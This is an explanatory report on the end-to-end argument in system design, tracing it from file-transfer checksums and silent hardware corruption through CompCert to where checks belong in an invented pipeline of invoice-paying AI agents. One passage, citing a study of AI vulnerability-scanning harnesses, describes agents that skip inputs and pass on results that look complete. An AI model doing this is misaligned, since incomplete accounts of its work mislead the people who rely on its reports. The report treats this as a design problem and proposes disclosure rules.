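# The End-to-End Argument and Where Verification Belongs

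## The original argument: moving a file without damage

The end-to-end argument is a principle for deciding where a function belongs in a computer system. It applies when work passes through several parts of a system, as a message passes through the machines of a network, and more than one part could perform the function. Such functions include catching errors, discarding duplicates, keeping data secret, and confirming delivery. According to the argument, many of these functions need the application at the ends of the system, because only the application has the information to perform them in full. The parts in between can save effort, but they cannot replace the work at the ends.

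The M.I.T. computer scientists Saltzer, Reed and Clark named the argument and gave its standard statement in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, which they presented at a conference in Paris in April 1981 and revised for journal publication in November 1984. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, ranks the argument among the most influential guides to designing communication protocols, but complains that engineers often apply it as dogma. The question of where to check work has come up again with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks. Companies now connect these agents in pipelines where each one works on the previous one's output, and someone has to decide which of them should check the work, since any of them could.

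Engineers followed the practice before anyone named it. Saltzer and colleagues recall that in the 1950s, analysts who kept files on large numbers of magnetic tapes repeatedly tried to build a "reliable tape subsystem". They failed because of flaky drives, careless operators and system crashes, and every application ended up with its own checks and recovery plan. In CYCLADES, a French research network that Louis Pouzin began to design in 1972, the computers at the edges corrected errors and the network only forwarded data. Pouzin could not make the state telephone companies whose lines he used correct errors, and he saw no reason for two levels of end-to-end protocol. "I thought one was enough," he says in *CYCLADES Network and Louis Pouzin 1971–1972*, from History of Computer Communications. The protocol for linking networks that Cerf and Kahn proposed in 1974, in *A Protocol for Packet Network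 Intercommunication*, also included end-to-end error checking.

### Careful file transfer

The 1984 paper bases its argument on one example, the task of copying a file undamaged from the disk of computer A to the disk of computer B. A network joins the two machines and carries data in packets, small blocks that each travel with a destination address. Designers usually build such a system in layers. A low layer moves bits across a single link, a higher one forwards packets from link to link, and the application at the top uses the service without handling the details of how it works. The transfer takes five steps.

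1. On A, the file transfer program asks the file system for the file, and the file system reads it from the disk and hands it over in blocks.
2. The program asks the communication system to send the file, and the communication system splits it into packets.
3. The network moves the packets from A to B.
4. On B, a communication program takes the data out of the packets and gives it to the part of the transfer program that runs there.
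5. That part asks B's file system to write the data to B's disk.

The transfer can go wrong at every point. The disk on A may return wrong data for a file that A stored correctly. The software on either machine may copy the data incorrectly from one area of memory to another. The processor or memory may have a brief hardware error during that copying. The network may drop a packet, change bits in it or deliver it twice. Either computer may crash partway through, with an unknown amount of the work done.

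Saltzer and colleagues reject the plan of reinforcing each step of the transfer, which would mean keeping duplicate copies, resending when timers expire, and adding redundant data wherever an error might slip in, until each fault is acceptably unlikely. They give two reasons. First, guarding against software mistakes this way requires writing correct programs, which is hard, and the person who writes the transfer program does not write all the other programs it depends on. Second, if faults are rare enough for the system to be useful at all, measures such as doing everything three times use more resources than the benefit justifies.

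The paper's own plan, "end-to-end check and retry", keeps the five steps and adds one at the end. It relies on a checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents that changes with almost any change to those contents. A stores a checksum with the file. After the transfer, the program on B reads the new copy back from B's disk, computes its checksum and sends the result to A. The program on A compares this with the original checksum. If the two match, it declares the transfer complete; if they differ, it can start again from the beginning. Most transfers succeed on the first attempt. Two or more failures on one file suggest that some part of the system needs repair.

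Reading the copy back from the disk matters because a checksum that B computed as the packets arrived would confirm only that the network had delivered the data intact. The data would still have to pass through B's memory and file system. By starting from the disk, the program tests what the user wanted, a good copy in storage, and it doesn't need to know what might have damaged the data.

Suppose the network adds a checksum to every packet, numbers the packets, and resends any that do not arrive intact, until undetected transmission errors are as rare as anyone likes. This removes one of the five dangers. The transfer program must still compute and compare its own checksum to guard against the other four, and that check would also catch network errors. The network's extra work therefore only reduces how often the transfer has to be repeated.

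Lampson's *Hints for Computer System Design* (1983) credits the observation to Saltzer and uses the same example. It also describes how little the intermediate checks can matter in practice. Users of a local network at Cambridge routinely copied whole 58-megabyte disk packs with only a check at the end. A copy took 20 minutes, and errors were so rare that users very seldom had to repeat one.

### Two claims in one argument

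The general argument covers any function that a communication system might perform for the applications that use it. Saltzer and colleagues argue that a designer can provide such a function "completely and correctly" only with the "knowledge and help" of the application at the end points, so the communication system cannot provide it alone. They add that an incomplete version inside the communication system may be useful "as a performance enhancement".

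The sentence and its bracket make two different claims:

- (a) A check at the ends is necessary. No set of checks along the way can take its place.
- (b) Once that check exists, intermediate checks affect what the work costs and not whether the result is correct.

Lampson puts both claims in one sentence, saying that error recovery at the application level is "absolutely necessary" and every other kind is "strictly for performance". The two are easy to accept together because the file transfer supports both, but claim (b) is much stronger. Claim (a) requires only that the intermediate checks leave a gap, while claim (b) requires that the end check leave no gap that matters and that the only consequence of a failure be another attempt.

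A short calculation shows why (b) holds for the file. Let q be the probability that one attempt damages the copy, and suppose that attempts are independent and the final comparison catches all damage. The program repeats the transfer until the checksums agree, so the copy it accepts is good whatever the value of q. Only the number of attempts depends on q, and it averages 1/(1 − q). That is about 1.01 attempts if one in a hundred fails, and 2 if half fail. A more reliable network lowers q, which reduces the number of attempts but cannot make the accepted copy any better. The saving can be large for a long file, as the paper's discussion of performance shows.

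The comparison does not catch quite all damage, so the word "completely" needs some care. Moors points out that two applications can keep a message completely secret with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message that they use only once, but that nothing guarantees integrity to the same standard. Damage can always turn a file into a different file with the same checksum. A longer checksum can make this as unlikely as one wishes. If damage scrambles the contents at random, a 64-bit checksum, the length Lampson suggests, misses about one damaged file in 18 billion billion. But faults are not always random, and Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) warn in *Principles of Computer System Design* that the assurance also depends on the checksum's algorithm and on the kinds of errors that are likely. For files, the remaining risk is small enough to ignore, and the 1984 paper requires only that it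 be "acceptably negligible". A check with a substantial miss rate, meaning the share of wrong results that it accepts, would put claim (b) in doubt but would not affect claim (a).

Saltzer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to delivery receipts, duplicate messages and encryption. The ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the Internet, notified the sender whenever it delivered a message to the destination computer. This was of little use to applications, which needed confirmation that the other computer had acted on the message, and only the application there could provide it. A network can discard duplicate packets that it has itself created, but when an impatient user or a restarted program sends a request again, the network handles it as a new message, and only the application can recognize it as a repeat. If the network encrypts all traffic, it must hold the keys, the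 data is readable once it arrives at the destination machine, and the application must still establish who sent it.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" also gives an example from banking. Policy and law require banks to audit their accounts, and an audit catches withdrawals from the wrong account as well as errors the underlying database made in coordinating its records. Since the bank will run the audit anyway, the paper suggests that a lightweight method that makes such database errors very rare may be a better choice than a more demanding one that eliminates them.

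"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" presents the argument as a guideline for analysing a design, "not an absolute rule". Applying it takes care in deciding what the ends are, because even a telephone conversation and a recorded voice message can call for different treatment. Saltzer and Kaashoek shorten the argument to the motto "The application knows best" and likewise treat it as one consideration for a designer to weigh against others.

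### Four premises

The paper does not list its premises, and there is little need to for file transfer, where they all hold. Four are worth separating before applying the argument to anything other than a file. The names and the division into four are this report's reconstruction.

*Coverage* is the premise that some faults occur at points no intermediate check covers. A packet checksum protects data on the wire, but not in a computer's memory or on its disk. "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a real case of such damage, caused by a faulty gateway at M.I.T. If intermediate checks covered every point at which a fault could enter, the end check would catch no additional faults and claim (a) would fail. Saltzer, Reed and Clark doubt that anyone can achieve this, chiefly because the faults include mistakes in software that other people wrote.

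*Knowledge* is the premise that the ends have what they need to recognise a right result. This is unusually easy for a file. The right result is a copy identical to the original, which is still on A's disk and can be represented by a single short number. Lampson says one of two problems with the strategy is that it "requires a cheap test for success". Without such a test, an engineer can agree that checking belongs at the end and still have no way to do it.

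*Recovery* depends on being able to retry after a failed check without too much loss. Sending a file again takes time and bandwidth but harms nobody. The original survives the failed attempt, and the program doesn't report the transfer as complete until the comparison succeeds, so a careful user won't rely on a bad copy. The Cambridge users risked 20 minutes of work each time. If a failed copy had erased the source disk, they could have detected the loss by checking afterward, but the check wouldn't have restored the data.

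The last premise is *trust*, that the ends check competently and in good faith. In the 1984 example, the same application runs on both machines, and the person who wants the file has good reason to want an honest comparison. But Moors observes that most applications never perform the end check. Their developers leave it to a lower layer, partly because checking is laborious and partly because they expect few errors inside their own machine. He concludes that trust, not the end-to-end argument, explains this arrangement. A program that does check must also allow for the possibility that the program, rather than the data, is at fault. Nor does an ordinary checksum protect against bad faith. Saltzer and Kaashoek mention the attacker who alters a message and then alters its checksum to match.

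The end check is indispensable because the other checks miss some faults, so claim (a) depends mainly on coverage. Claim (b) depends on the remaining three. For earlier checks to do no more than save work, the end check must recognise wrong results, someone must carry it out properly, and there must still be time to correct any errors.

### A pipeline that pays invoices

An invented example can test these premises on AI agents. A British company buys 40 chairs from a German supplier at €120 each, and the supplier sends an invoice for €4,800. Five agents process the invoice. Agent 1 extracts the supplier, the items, the amount and the bank details. Agent 2 matches these against the purchase order, which records what the company agreed to buy and at what price. Agent 3 converts the amount into pounds, which is £4,080 at a rate of 0.85. Agent 4 drafts the payment, and agent 5 sends it to the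 bank.

Each agent is a stage of the pipeline, and passing work from one stage to the next is a handoff. The company is the principal, the party the pipeline acts for. An intermediate check is any test made at or between stages before the final result exists, such as agent 2 confirming that the invoice quantity matches the quantity ordered. An end check tests whether the final result achieves the purpose of the whole task, which here means that the company has paid the right supplier the right amount, once, for goods it ordered and received.

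Real systems divide the work in a similar way. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes separate agents for capturing invoices, validating them against purchase orders and contracts, proposing payments, executing them, and looking for duplicates. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) includes handoffs in its evaluation, comparing those the agents made with those they should have made.

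The dangers to the file have close relatives among the dangers to the payment.

| File transfer | Invoice pipeline |
|---|---|
| The disk returns wrong data | Agent 1 misreads a poor scan and reports €4,300 |
| Software makes a copying mistake | Agent 4 puts another supplier's bank details into the draft |
| The processor or memory has a passing error | Agent 3 usually converts correctly but on this run applies the rate backwards |
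| The network drops, alters or repeats a packet | A handoff loses the currency, or passes the same invoice on twice |
| A computer crashes part way through | Agent 5 stops after instructing the bank and before recording that it has done so |

*AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for general-purpose agents, uses a similar end check. In one task, an agent must compare six supplier invoices, line by line, with purchase orders and records of goods received, and post to the accounts only those that match in full. The agent is scored on the invoices it has actually posted. In one version of the task, the first posting returns only the word "submitted", so the agent must check the ledger to find out what happened. The file program reads the copy back from the disk for the same reason. The same problem arose with ARPANET acknowledgements, which showed that a message had been delivered but not that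 the recipient had acted on it.

People who design agent systems disagree about how much of the end-to-end argument applies to their work. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), a proposal for networks of agents that delegate work to one another, calculates how checks at each handoff improve the odds that a chain succeeds. But it calls the result a planning tool and, citing the end-to-end argument, leaves "semantic correctness" to the endpoints. *VReAct* (2026), a design that adds a verification layer to an agent, takes nearly the opposite view. It treats verification as a structural part of the system, like testing in software engineering, rather than an optimisation, arguing that in a long task one unchecked intermediate result "contaminates everything downstream".

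Contamination by itself does not refute claim (b). If agent 1 misreads the amount and every later agent builds on the mistake, a sound end check made before the money leaves will still reject the payment, and the company will have wasted only five agents' work. The case for treating intermediate checks as structural is strong when the end check would accept the contaminated result or come too late. So the dispute is more about whether the 1984 paper's premises hold for agents than about its logic.

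A network should deliver exactly what it received, whereas agents are supposed to change what they receive. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe a layered system in which no layer is expected, "or even permitted", to interpret the data that the layer above hands down, which is why comparing two checksums can show whether a transfer succeeded. The invoice pipeline takes in a PDF and produces an instruction to a bank, so it would have failed if it passed the invoice through unaltered. Even if agent 3's figure of £4,080 is correct, it won't match the €4,800 it was computed from. The right file was on A's disk before the transfer began, but no finished copy of the right payment exists for the company to compare with the one its agents have drafted.

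The same difference lets the middle stages check things that a router cannot. A router has no information about what a chair should cost. Agent 2 has the purchase order and may be better placed to notice a wrong price than agent 5, which sees only a payee and a sum. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research agenda for agents that work with databases, treats reliability as a contract over the whole path from the user's intent to the system's effects, yet places the checks "where the relevant information already exists". In a network, that information is nearly always at the ends, but in the invoice pipeline some of it is at agent 2.

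## Why checking every step may not check the whole

Anyone who wants to omit the end check has to deny the coverage premise, which is that some faults occur at points no intermediate check covers. The obvious way to make that premise false is to check every step, and Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at M.I.T. that seemed to do so.

The network consisted of several local networks joined by gateways, computers that pass packets from one network to the next. Its designers thought the main danger was damage to bits in transmission, so they put a checksum on each packet for every hop between gateways. Application programmers knew about the checksum and assumed that the network was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it was in a gateway's memory. One gateway developed an intermittent fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes as it copied data from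 its input buffer to its output buffer. Many source files of an operating system passed through this gateway repeatedly, and some were damaged. Their owners had to compare the files by hand with old listings and correct them.

The hop checksums worked as designed. A packet arrived at the gateway undamaged, so its checksum matched. The gateway then swapped two bytes and sent the packet on with a checksum that matched the swapped data, so the next gateway accepted it too. Longer checksums on each hop would not have helped, because the swap happened between one check and the next. If the swaps fell at random, a file of 50,000 bytes had about a 5% chance of damage on each pass, and about a 63% chance after 20 passes.

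The designers had checked every step on their list, but the list included the links and left out the gateways. Any such list depends on someone's idea of where faults come from, so a fault that nobody thought of is likely to be left off the list and go unchecked.

The programmers' behaviour is a separate problem, and it bears on claim (b), that intermediate checks affect only efficiency. The programmers could have compared checksums of whole files, as in careful file transfer, but the hop checksum gave them a reason not to. Claim (b) assumes that users keep the end check whatever checks are made along the way. If hop checks remove 99 of every 100 faults and users still compare their files at the end, the hop checks save them retries. But if users stop comparing because the hop checks exist, one fault in a hundred gets through, whereas careful users on a network without hop checks would have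 caught almost all of them. A clerk who sees "matched to purchase order" beside every payment has the same reason to approve it without looking.

### How common such faults are

One bad gateway might be an isolated case. Jonathan Stone and Craig Partridge looked for similar damage on the Internet in *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree* (2000). Individual links protect packets with a cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, a strong checksum that should miss only about one error in 4 billion. TCP, the protocol most Internet applications used for reliable delivery, adds a weaker checksum that the sending computer computes and the receiving computer verifies. If a packet passes the CRC on every link but fails the TCP checksum, the damage almost certainly did not occur on a link.

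Over two years, Stone and Partridge collected nearly 500,000 packets from live traffic that had failed a checksum. Between one packet in 1,100 and one in 32,000 failed the TCP checksum, and in one hour-long test, one in 400 did. They sorted the errors into nearly 100 patterns and could suggest causes for about half of them, including memory faults and bugs in TCP software. They also estimated that between one packet in 16 million and one in 10 billion carries an error that the TCP checksum misses too. They advised applications to add their own checksums.

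Those faults mostly affected data that machines were storing or passing on. Processors can also miscalculate without any sign of an error, so the program continues with the wrong result. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Meta (2025) mentions a case in which one wrong computation led to missing rows in a data-processing application.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres silently produce wrong results, even though they passed their manufacturers' tests. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms, and these are lower bounds because the tests that expose such chips are not thorough. For comparison, Meta estimates that randomly flipped bits, an older problem, cause one fault per million devices. A defective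 chip is right nearly all the time, and in Google's tests the median one gave a wrong output about once in 51 days of continuous checking.

Mitra and colleagues also show how many defects get past successive layers of checks. On one widely deployed server platform, tests before the machines went into use found 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually identified. Tests during use found 29%, and an automated search for suspicious events found another 49%. The remaining 10%, or 393 machines per million, were found only by checks that engineers had built into critical services. These figures exclude the defective machines that escaped every check, since nobody can count them.

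In ByteDance's clusters for training language models, the standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective graphics processors (GPUs). In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 of these GPUs and found that a GPU could pass a general test and fail only on particular operations with particular numbers. Memory error counts, temperatures and clock speeds looked the same as on healthy GPUs. The researchers conclude that such errors can be detected only by verifying the output.

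In the ByteDance study, computing a checksum after every operation on the GPU added 684% to the running time and reached only 73.8% coverage. The 1984 paper had already rejected reinforcing each step partly because of the overhead. The ByteDance study also showed that a check can disturb the step it is meant to test. On two of the GPUs, heavy monitoring made the errors less frequent, apparently because the extra work changed the timing and hid the fault.

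But they don't show that just any check at the end will do. Engineers judge a training run mainly by its loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. When Zheng and colleagues deliberately altered a tenth of the values in the computation, by as much as 10% each, the loss at first moved by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. Once something looks wrong, engineers can use the method Zheng and colleagues developed, which repeats the same training steps on two groups of GPUs and compares checksums at the handoffs between parts of the model. Any difference points to a defective device.

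### An invoice that arrives twice

In all of these cases, some component was faulty. The whole can also go wrong when every component works. Duplicate requests are the simplest example.

Duplicate suppression means recognising a repeated request and acting on it only once. Commonly, the sender numbers its messages and the receiver discards any number it has already handled, but if the sender makes the same request afresh, it gets a new number and the receiver acts on it again. Saltzer and colleagues describe a data storage system called SWALLOW that avoids this problem by putting the test in the application. Each write request specifies the object and version it is for, so the storage server can recognise a repeated write even when it arrives in a new message, and the network needs no duplicate suppression.

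Suppose the German supplier has waited three weeks for its €4,800, and a clerk there bills the company for the 40 chairs again, this time as invoice 2291 instead of 2207. Both invoices go into the pipeline. Agent 1 reads the second one correctly. Agent 2 finds a matching purchase order from this supplier for 40 chairs at €120 each. Agent 3 converts the amount to £4,080 at the correct rate, and agent 4 drafts a payment with the correct bank details. Agent 5 searches its records for an earlier payment of invoice 2291, finds none, and sends the money. The company has now paid £8,160 for chairs that cost £4,080.

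These checks were all correct, but each covered a single invoice. Whether the company has paid only once depends on all its payments for the order, so more accurate agents would still have paid twice.

A ban on paying the same supplier the same sum twice would have stopped the second payment, but it would also stop legitimate ones. The supplier might deliver 20 chairs in May and 20 in June, and send two invoices for €2,400 each. To tell a duplicate bill from a legitimate one, a check has to compare the total already paid on the order with what the company has ordered and received. Such a check works like SWALLOW's because it identifies a payment by the debt it settles rather than by the invoice number.

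### When checked steps do suffice

A defender of stepwise checking can answer that this pipeline was badly specified, because nobody had made agent 2 responsible for confirming that the order was still unpaid. Adding that duty would close the gap. More generally, if the duties of all the stages together imply the goal, and every stage does its duty, then the pipeline must reach the goal and an end check would find no errors.

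This is the strongest objection to the coverage premise, and computer scientists have a developed method behind it, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each stage has a contract, which sets out what the stage may assume about its input and what it must guarantee about its output. Write Aᵢ for the assumption of stage i and Gᵢ for its guarantee. A pipeline of n stages is correct if four conditions hold:

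- The original input satisfies A₁.
- Every stage that receives an input satisfying Aᵢ produces an output satisfying Gᵢ.
- Each guarantee Gᵢ implies the next assumption, Aᵢ₊₁.
- The guarantees G₁ to Gₙ together imply the goal.

Claim (a) is false for any system that meets all four conditions, because checks along the way replace the check at the end. The M.I.T. gateway failed the second condition because it did not pass on the data it had received. The invoice pipeline failed the fourth because its agents met their contracts without achieving the goal.

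Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, shows that a large and useful program can meet such conditions. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. Leroy's compiler, CompCert, does this for a large subset of the C language in 14 passes, with 8 intermediate languages along the way. It comes with a proof, which a computer has checked, of the following property:

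If Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B, for every behaviour B that is not an error.

Here S is the source program, C is the code compiled from it, and S ⇓ B means that S runs with observable behaviour B, which includes all its input and output. In other words, the compiled program does what the source program would have done.

The passes combine easily because this property carries over from one to the next. If the output of pass 1 behaves like the source, and the output of pass 2 behaves like the output of pass 1, then the output of pass 2 behaves like the source. Leroy calls the proof "trivial", but it relies on demanding conditions. Every intermediate language needs an exact mathematical definition of what its programs do. A pass that cannot complete must stop with an error that carries through to the final result. CompCert may fail to compile a program, but it must never silently produce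 wrong code.

Leroy also allows a pass to use code that nobody has proved correct. A separate program, called a validator, then compares the pass's output with its input and rejects anything it cannot confirm. A proof that the validator never accepts a wrong translation gives as strong a guarantee as a proof of the pass itself. This matters for AI agents because nobody can prove that a language model will always be right, but somebody might prove that a small program checking the model's output never accepts a wrong answer.

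In 2011, compiler researchers tested CompCert with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and looked for disagreements. Over three years they reported 325 bugs in 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested had some. They found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in the front end, which the proof did not cover. One made the compiled program return 0 for a comparison whose correct answer was 1. They also found a problem at the other end of the compiler, where CompCert's formal description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The description relied on the assembler, which runs after CompCert, to reject numbers that were too large, and it did. The researchers found no wrong-code bugs in the verified middle of CompCert, although every other compiler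 had them there and the search used about six years of processor time.

Later experience fits this pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reports that none of CompCert's known problems were in the verified parts. Most were in the last, unverified step, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. For example, an offshoot of CompCert printed "and" instead of "nand", the opposite operation.

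Monniaux and Boulmé also found false contracts. CompCert's specification lists the registers, the processor's small internal storage slots, that certain instructions overwrite. On several types of processor the list was incomplete. This seems to have done no harm, because the compiler happened not to keep anything important in the missing registers. But a programmer could have added an optimisation that used them and proved it correct against the specification. CompCert would then have generated wrong code even though every proof was still valid. The proofs also don't cover the chip on which the compiler runs, which may be one of the thousand in a million that Google found to be faulty.

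Engineers who depend on CompCert for safety still test the whole system. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the company Framatome builds software that shuts down nuclear reactors. Engineers draw a diagram of the control logic, and a generator turns it into C code. An independent verifier then confirms that every block and connection in the diagram has an exact counterpart in the code, and that the code runs the blocks in a permissible order. The verifier must not share any source code with the generator, because a fault in shared code could cause the generator to make an error that the verifier then misses. CompCert compiles the code only after the verifier succeeds.

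Even so, Berard and Kreckel write that this verification "does not and will not obsolete" comprehensive validation of the system. The verified chain connects the diagram to the running code, which lets engineers trust their simulations, since they usually run them on the diagram and not on the finished code. But it cannot show that the diagram gives the right response to an emergency at the plant.

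### Relays without proofs

Few systems come with proofs, but some still rely on each step being done carefully. *The end-to-end argument and application design*, by Clark and Blumenthal, gives email as an example. A message goes from the sender to a server, then to the recipient's server, and then to the recipient, and the sender gets no confirmation that it arrived. The designers used relays because the sender and recipient might never be online at the same time. They required every relay to meet a very high standard and considered end-to-end confirmation unnecessary.

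In their 1984 paper, Saltzer and colleagues accept that a computer can take responsibility for acting on a message when it accepts delivery, and that some applications then need no end-to-end acknowledgement. They say an application still needs one if the recipient may refuse, or if one action should happen only if others succeed. Payments need one because a bank can refuse an instruction.

Clark and Blumenthal also describe email users who added their own end-to-end check because a relay was unreliable. A volunteer who spent two years in Africa had to use a mail server that often crashed or lost messages. The users there began to number their emails in the subject line and acknowledge the numbers they received. A person who had received messages 7 and 9 could tell that number 8 was missing, and a sender who got no acknowledgement could send the message again.

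For Clark and Blumenthal, being careful means making a defensible judgement about which parts of a system are reliable and adding checks to make up for the rest. On this view, the coverage premise is true of some systems and false of others, and one has to find out which. Email users elsewhere didn't need confirmations because their relays kept the contract. But a server that loses a message in a crash cannot report the loss, so only the people at the ends noticed. Even a system that relies on its steps needs some evidence from the ends that the steps are working.

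### What the agents' contracts would need

The objection applies to the invoice pipeline only if the agents' contracts together imply its goal. The five agents' duties fall short of this in more than one place. Apart from the repeated invoice, no agent consults a record of deliveries, so the company could pay for chairs that never arrived. A sufficient set of contracts would include at least these clauses:

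| Part of the goal | Clause that would secure it | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Right supplier | The bank details in the draft are those the company holds on file for this supplier | Agent 4 |
| Right amount | Price and quantity agree with the order, and the sum in pounds equals the sum in euros times the day's rate | Agents 2 and 3 |
| Once | Payments made and pending for the order never exceed its value | Agents 2 and 5 |
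| Goods received | The invoice covers only goods that have arrived and that no earlier invoice has covered | Agent 2 |

Neighbouring stages must also interpret the written clauses in the same way. If agent 3 guarantees an amount in pounds and agent 5 assumes an amount in pence, a figure of 4,080 passes any format check, and the supplier receives £40.80 instead of £4,080. Monniaux and Boulmé point out a similar weakness in CompCert. When a short number sits in a long register, different parts of the system may assume different things about the unused space, and no proof establishes that they agree.

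A guarantee also has to remain true until the last stage relies on it. If both invoices for the chairs arrive on the same morning, agent 2 may find the order unpaid each time and approve both before agent 5 has paid either. The contract would have to require agent 2 to reserve the money when it approves an invoice, so that the second approval fails. CompCert's passes don't have this problem, because the program doesn't change while they translate it.

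Stages must also report what they leave out. CompCert stops with an error when it cannot finish, but an agent can skip part of its input and pass on a result that looks complete. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026), a study of AI systems that scan software for security flaws, proposes a strict rule for disclosing such omissions. A system has disclosed a dropped item only if its deliverable names the item or gives a count of skipped items that changed because of the drop and that a reader can trace to it. A report that covers 7 files instead of 8 does not meet this rule, nor does a warning that appears only outside the deliverable. An agent that received 200 invoices and passed on 197 would have to account for the other three in its deliverable.

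Finally, somebody has to establish that each agent keeps its contract, and how hard that is depends on the clause. A few lines of ordinary code can multiply €4,800 by 0.85 and reject any answer except €4,080, or compare two account numbers digit by digit. Such code could serve the same role as Leroy's validators, however unreliable the agents it checks. Agent 1's contract is much harder to check, because there is no exact definition of what a scanned invoice means. A second agent could read the same scan, but it may make the same mistake if it runs on the same language model. Framatome forbids shared code to avoid this danger.

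With good validators for agents 3 and 4, the company could leave the currency conversion and the account number out of its end check, but it would still have to check the reading of the invoice there. Suppose agent 1 overlooks a line at the foot of the page that gives a 2% discount. The remaining figures agree with the purchase order, every later stage satisfies its contract, and the company pays €96 too much.

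## Which party in a pipeline is the end

The company that missed the 2% discount, and so lost €96, is the only end in the sense that the end-to-end argument requires. It needed an end check, which it might also have placed with Agent 5, the last agent to handle the payment; at the bank's computer, the last machine that the instruction reaches; or with a clerk who may look over the day's payments before going home. None of these three is the end.

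The end of a task is the party whose purpose the task serves, or a point acting for that party, where one can judge whether the whole task succeeded. Moors's simpler rule is that the ends are the points that originally generate or ultimately consume the information. His rule works for most messages because the recipient usually wanted the message to arrive. But Clark and Blumenthal describe a case where the data is in one city and the party whose purpose it serves is in another.

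A person in St. Louis wants to copy a file from a computer in San Francisco to one in Boston. She has the San Francisco computer compute a checksum of the file and send it to her, then tells the two computers to make the transfer. Afterward, she has the Boston computer compute and send her a checksum of its copy, and she compares the two. The file never passes through St. Louis. The two computers are the source and destination of the data, but Clark and Blumenthal regard them as her agents. She wanted the file in Boston, and she uses the comparison to decide whether it arrived intact.

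By the same reasoning, the last stage of a pipeline is not its end. A stage is last only because of how a designer divided the work. If the company adds a sixth agent to file the bank's confirmation, agent 5 is no longer last, but the same people still need the payment to be right.

A program can run on the last machine in a pipeline without being the endpoint. Moors complains of a popular belief that TCP, the Internet's protocol for reliable delivery, is the endpoint of a file transfer. TCP runs on the destination computer, but it finishes before the file reaches the disk, so it cannot detect a bad copy there.

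Looking at the output doesn't make a person the end, either. People make good ends in the 1984 paper because they want a particular result and can find out whether they got it. An airline's reservation agent, for example, will keep trying through crashes and delays until the system confirms or refuses the booking, so Saltzer and colleagues conclude that the system need not guarantee that an unconfirmed request survives a crash. The clerk who looks over the payments sees 60 plausible names and sums but has no invoices to compare them with.

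### The same speech with different ends

The same data can need different checks depending on how people use it. Saltzer and colleagues give the example of a network that carries digitised speech. In a live phone call, the ends are the two people talking. If the network has to deliver every packet perfectly, it must resend damaged packets and hold back later ones until the replacements arrive, and these delays disrupt the conversation. It is better to play the damaged packet as it is, or to fill the gap with silence, noise or a repeat of the previous packet. If a word gets lost, the listener can ask the speaker to say it again, so the two people do the checking and retrying themselves.

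Now suppose the network delivers the same packets to a machine that records a message. A short delay does no harm, because nobody is listening yet. Accuracy matters more, because the person who plays the message later cannot ask the caller to repeat a sentence. Error correction inside the network, which would have spoiled the call, therefore helps. The storage system acts as the receiving end on behalf of that listener, so it should put the packets in order and discard duplicates.

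An invoice can have more than one use too. If the company uses it only for payment, agent 1 can misread the supplier's phone number and the payment will still go through correctly, so checking the number is unnecessary. But if the company also uses agent 1's output as its list of supplier contacts, people will call the wrong number, because the check on the payment doesn't catch that error.

### What a receipt confirms

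The ARPANET's delivery notice, a packet called Request For Next Message, confirmed only that a message had arrived. Applications needed the other end to report whether it had acted on the message.

The notice did help the network limit congestion, because the ARPANET at first refused to accept another message for the same destination until the notice for the previous one had come back. The people running the network needed to know about delivery, so the notice was enough for them.

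SWALLOW, the storage system that recognises repeated writes, uses no delivery notices. A program that writes data needs confirmation that the server has stored it safely, which only the higher levels of the system can provide. When a program reads data, the returned data serves as the acknowledgement. According to Saltzer and colleagues, leaving out the notices halved the number of messages.

When agent 5 sends a payment instruction, the bank's computer may reply that it has received it, but the bank could still refuse to pay. A later notice that £4,080 (the €4,800 invoice in pounds) has left the account rules out a refusal, but the company might not have owed the money, or might have paid it already. A receipt can confirm only what its sender could observe, and the bank has no record of the chairs, so it can't confirm that the company owed the money.

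*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a more informative receipt for chains of agents run by different organisations. The software that runs an agent, rather than the language model, computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each output and signs a record of it. In the strongest version, the organisation that handed over the task must also sign. After an incident, investigators could establish who released a particular text and who authorised the handoff. The paper states that a signature cannot establish that an output was benign. If agent 4 drafts a payment to the wrong supplier, its signed record will prove that the draft came from agent 4 but won't show that the supplier is wrong.

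### One party's end is another's middle

Which party is the end depends on the function as well as the system. Two people who want to keep a message secret should encrypt it themselves. But an organisation may also want to stop its own users and programs from deliberately sending secrets out, and Saltzer and colleagues accept that the network may need to encrypt all traffic for that purpose. Moors gives the example of armed forces, which use ordinary commercial computers but need assurance that these will not leak secrets, and so commonly encrypt the links between them. The user of such a computer would see link encryption as an incomplete measure somewhere in the middle, but the organisation responsible for the secrets sees the user's computer as one of the things that might go wrong.

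Clark and Blumenthal write that "sometimes one actor's end is another actor's middle". Wiretapping is one of their examples. A mail server relays messages between two people exchanging email, but it is also a natural place for the police to intercept those messages, and the wiretap succeeds or fails there.

The bank in the invoice example may hold up a payment to screen it for fraud or money laundering. This check is separate from the company's. The bank is the end for its own legal duties, so it would screen even a payment that the company had verified perfectly. The screening doesn't establish that the company owes the money, since a payment that passes may still be the second one for the same chairs.

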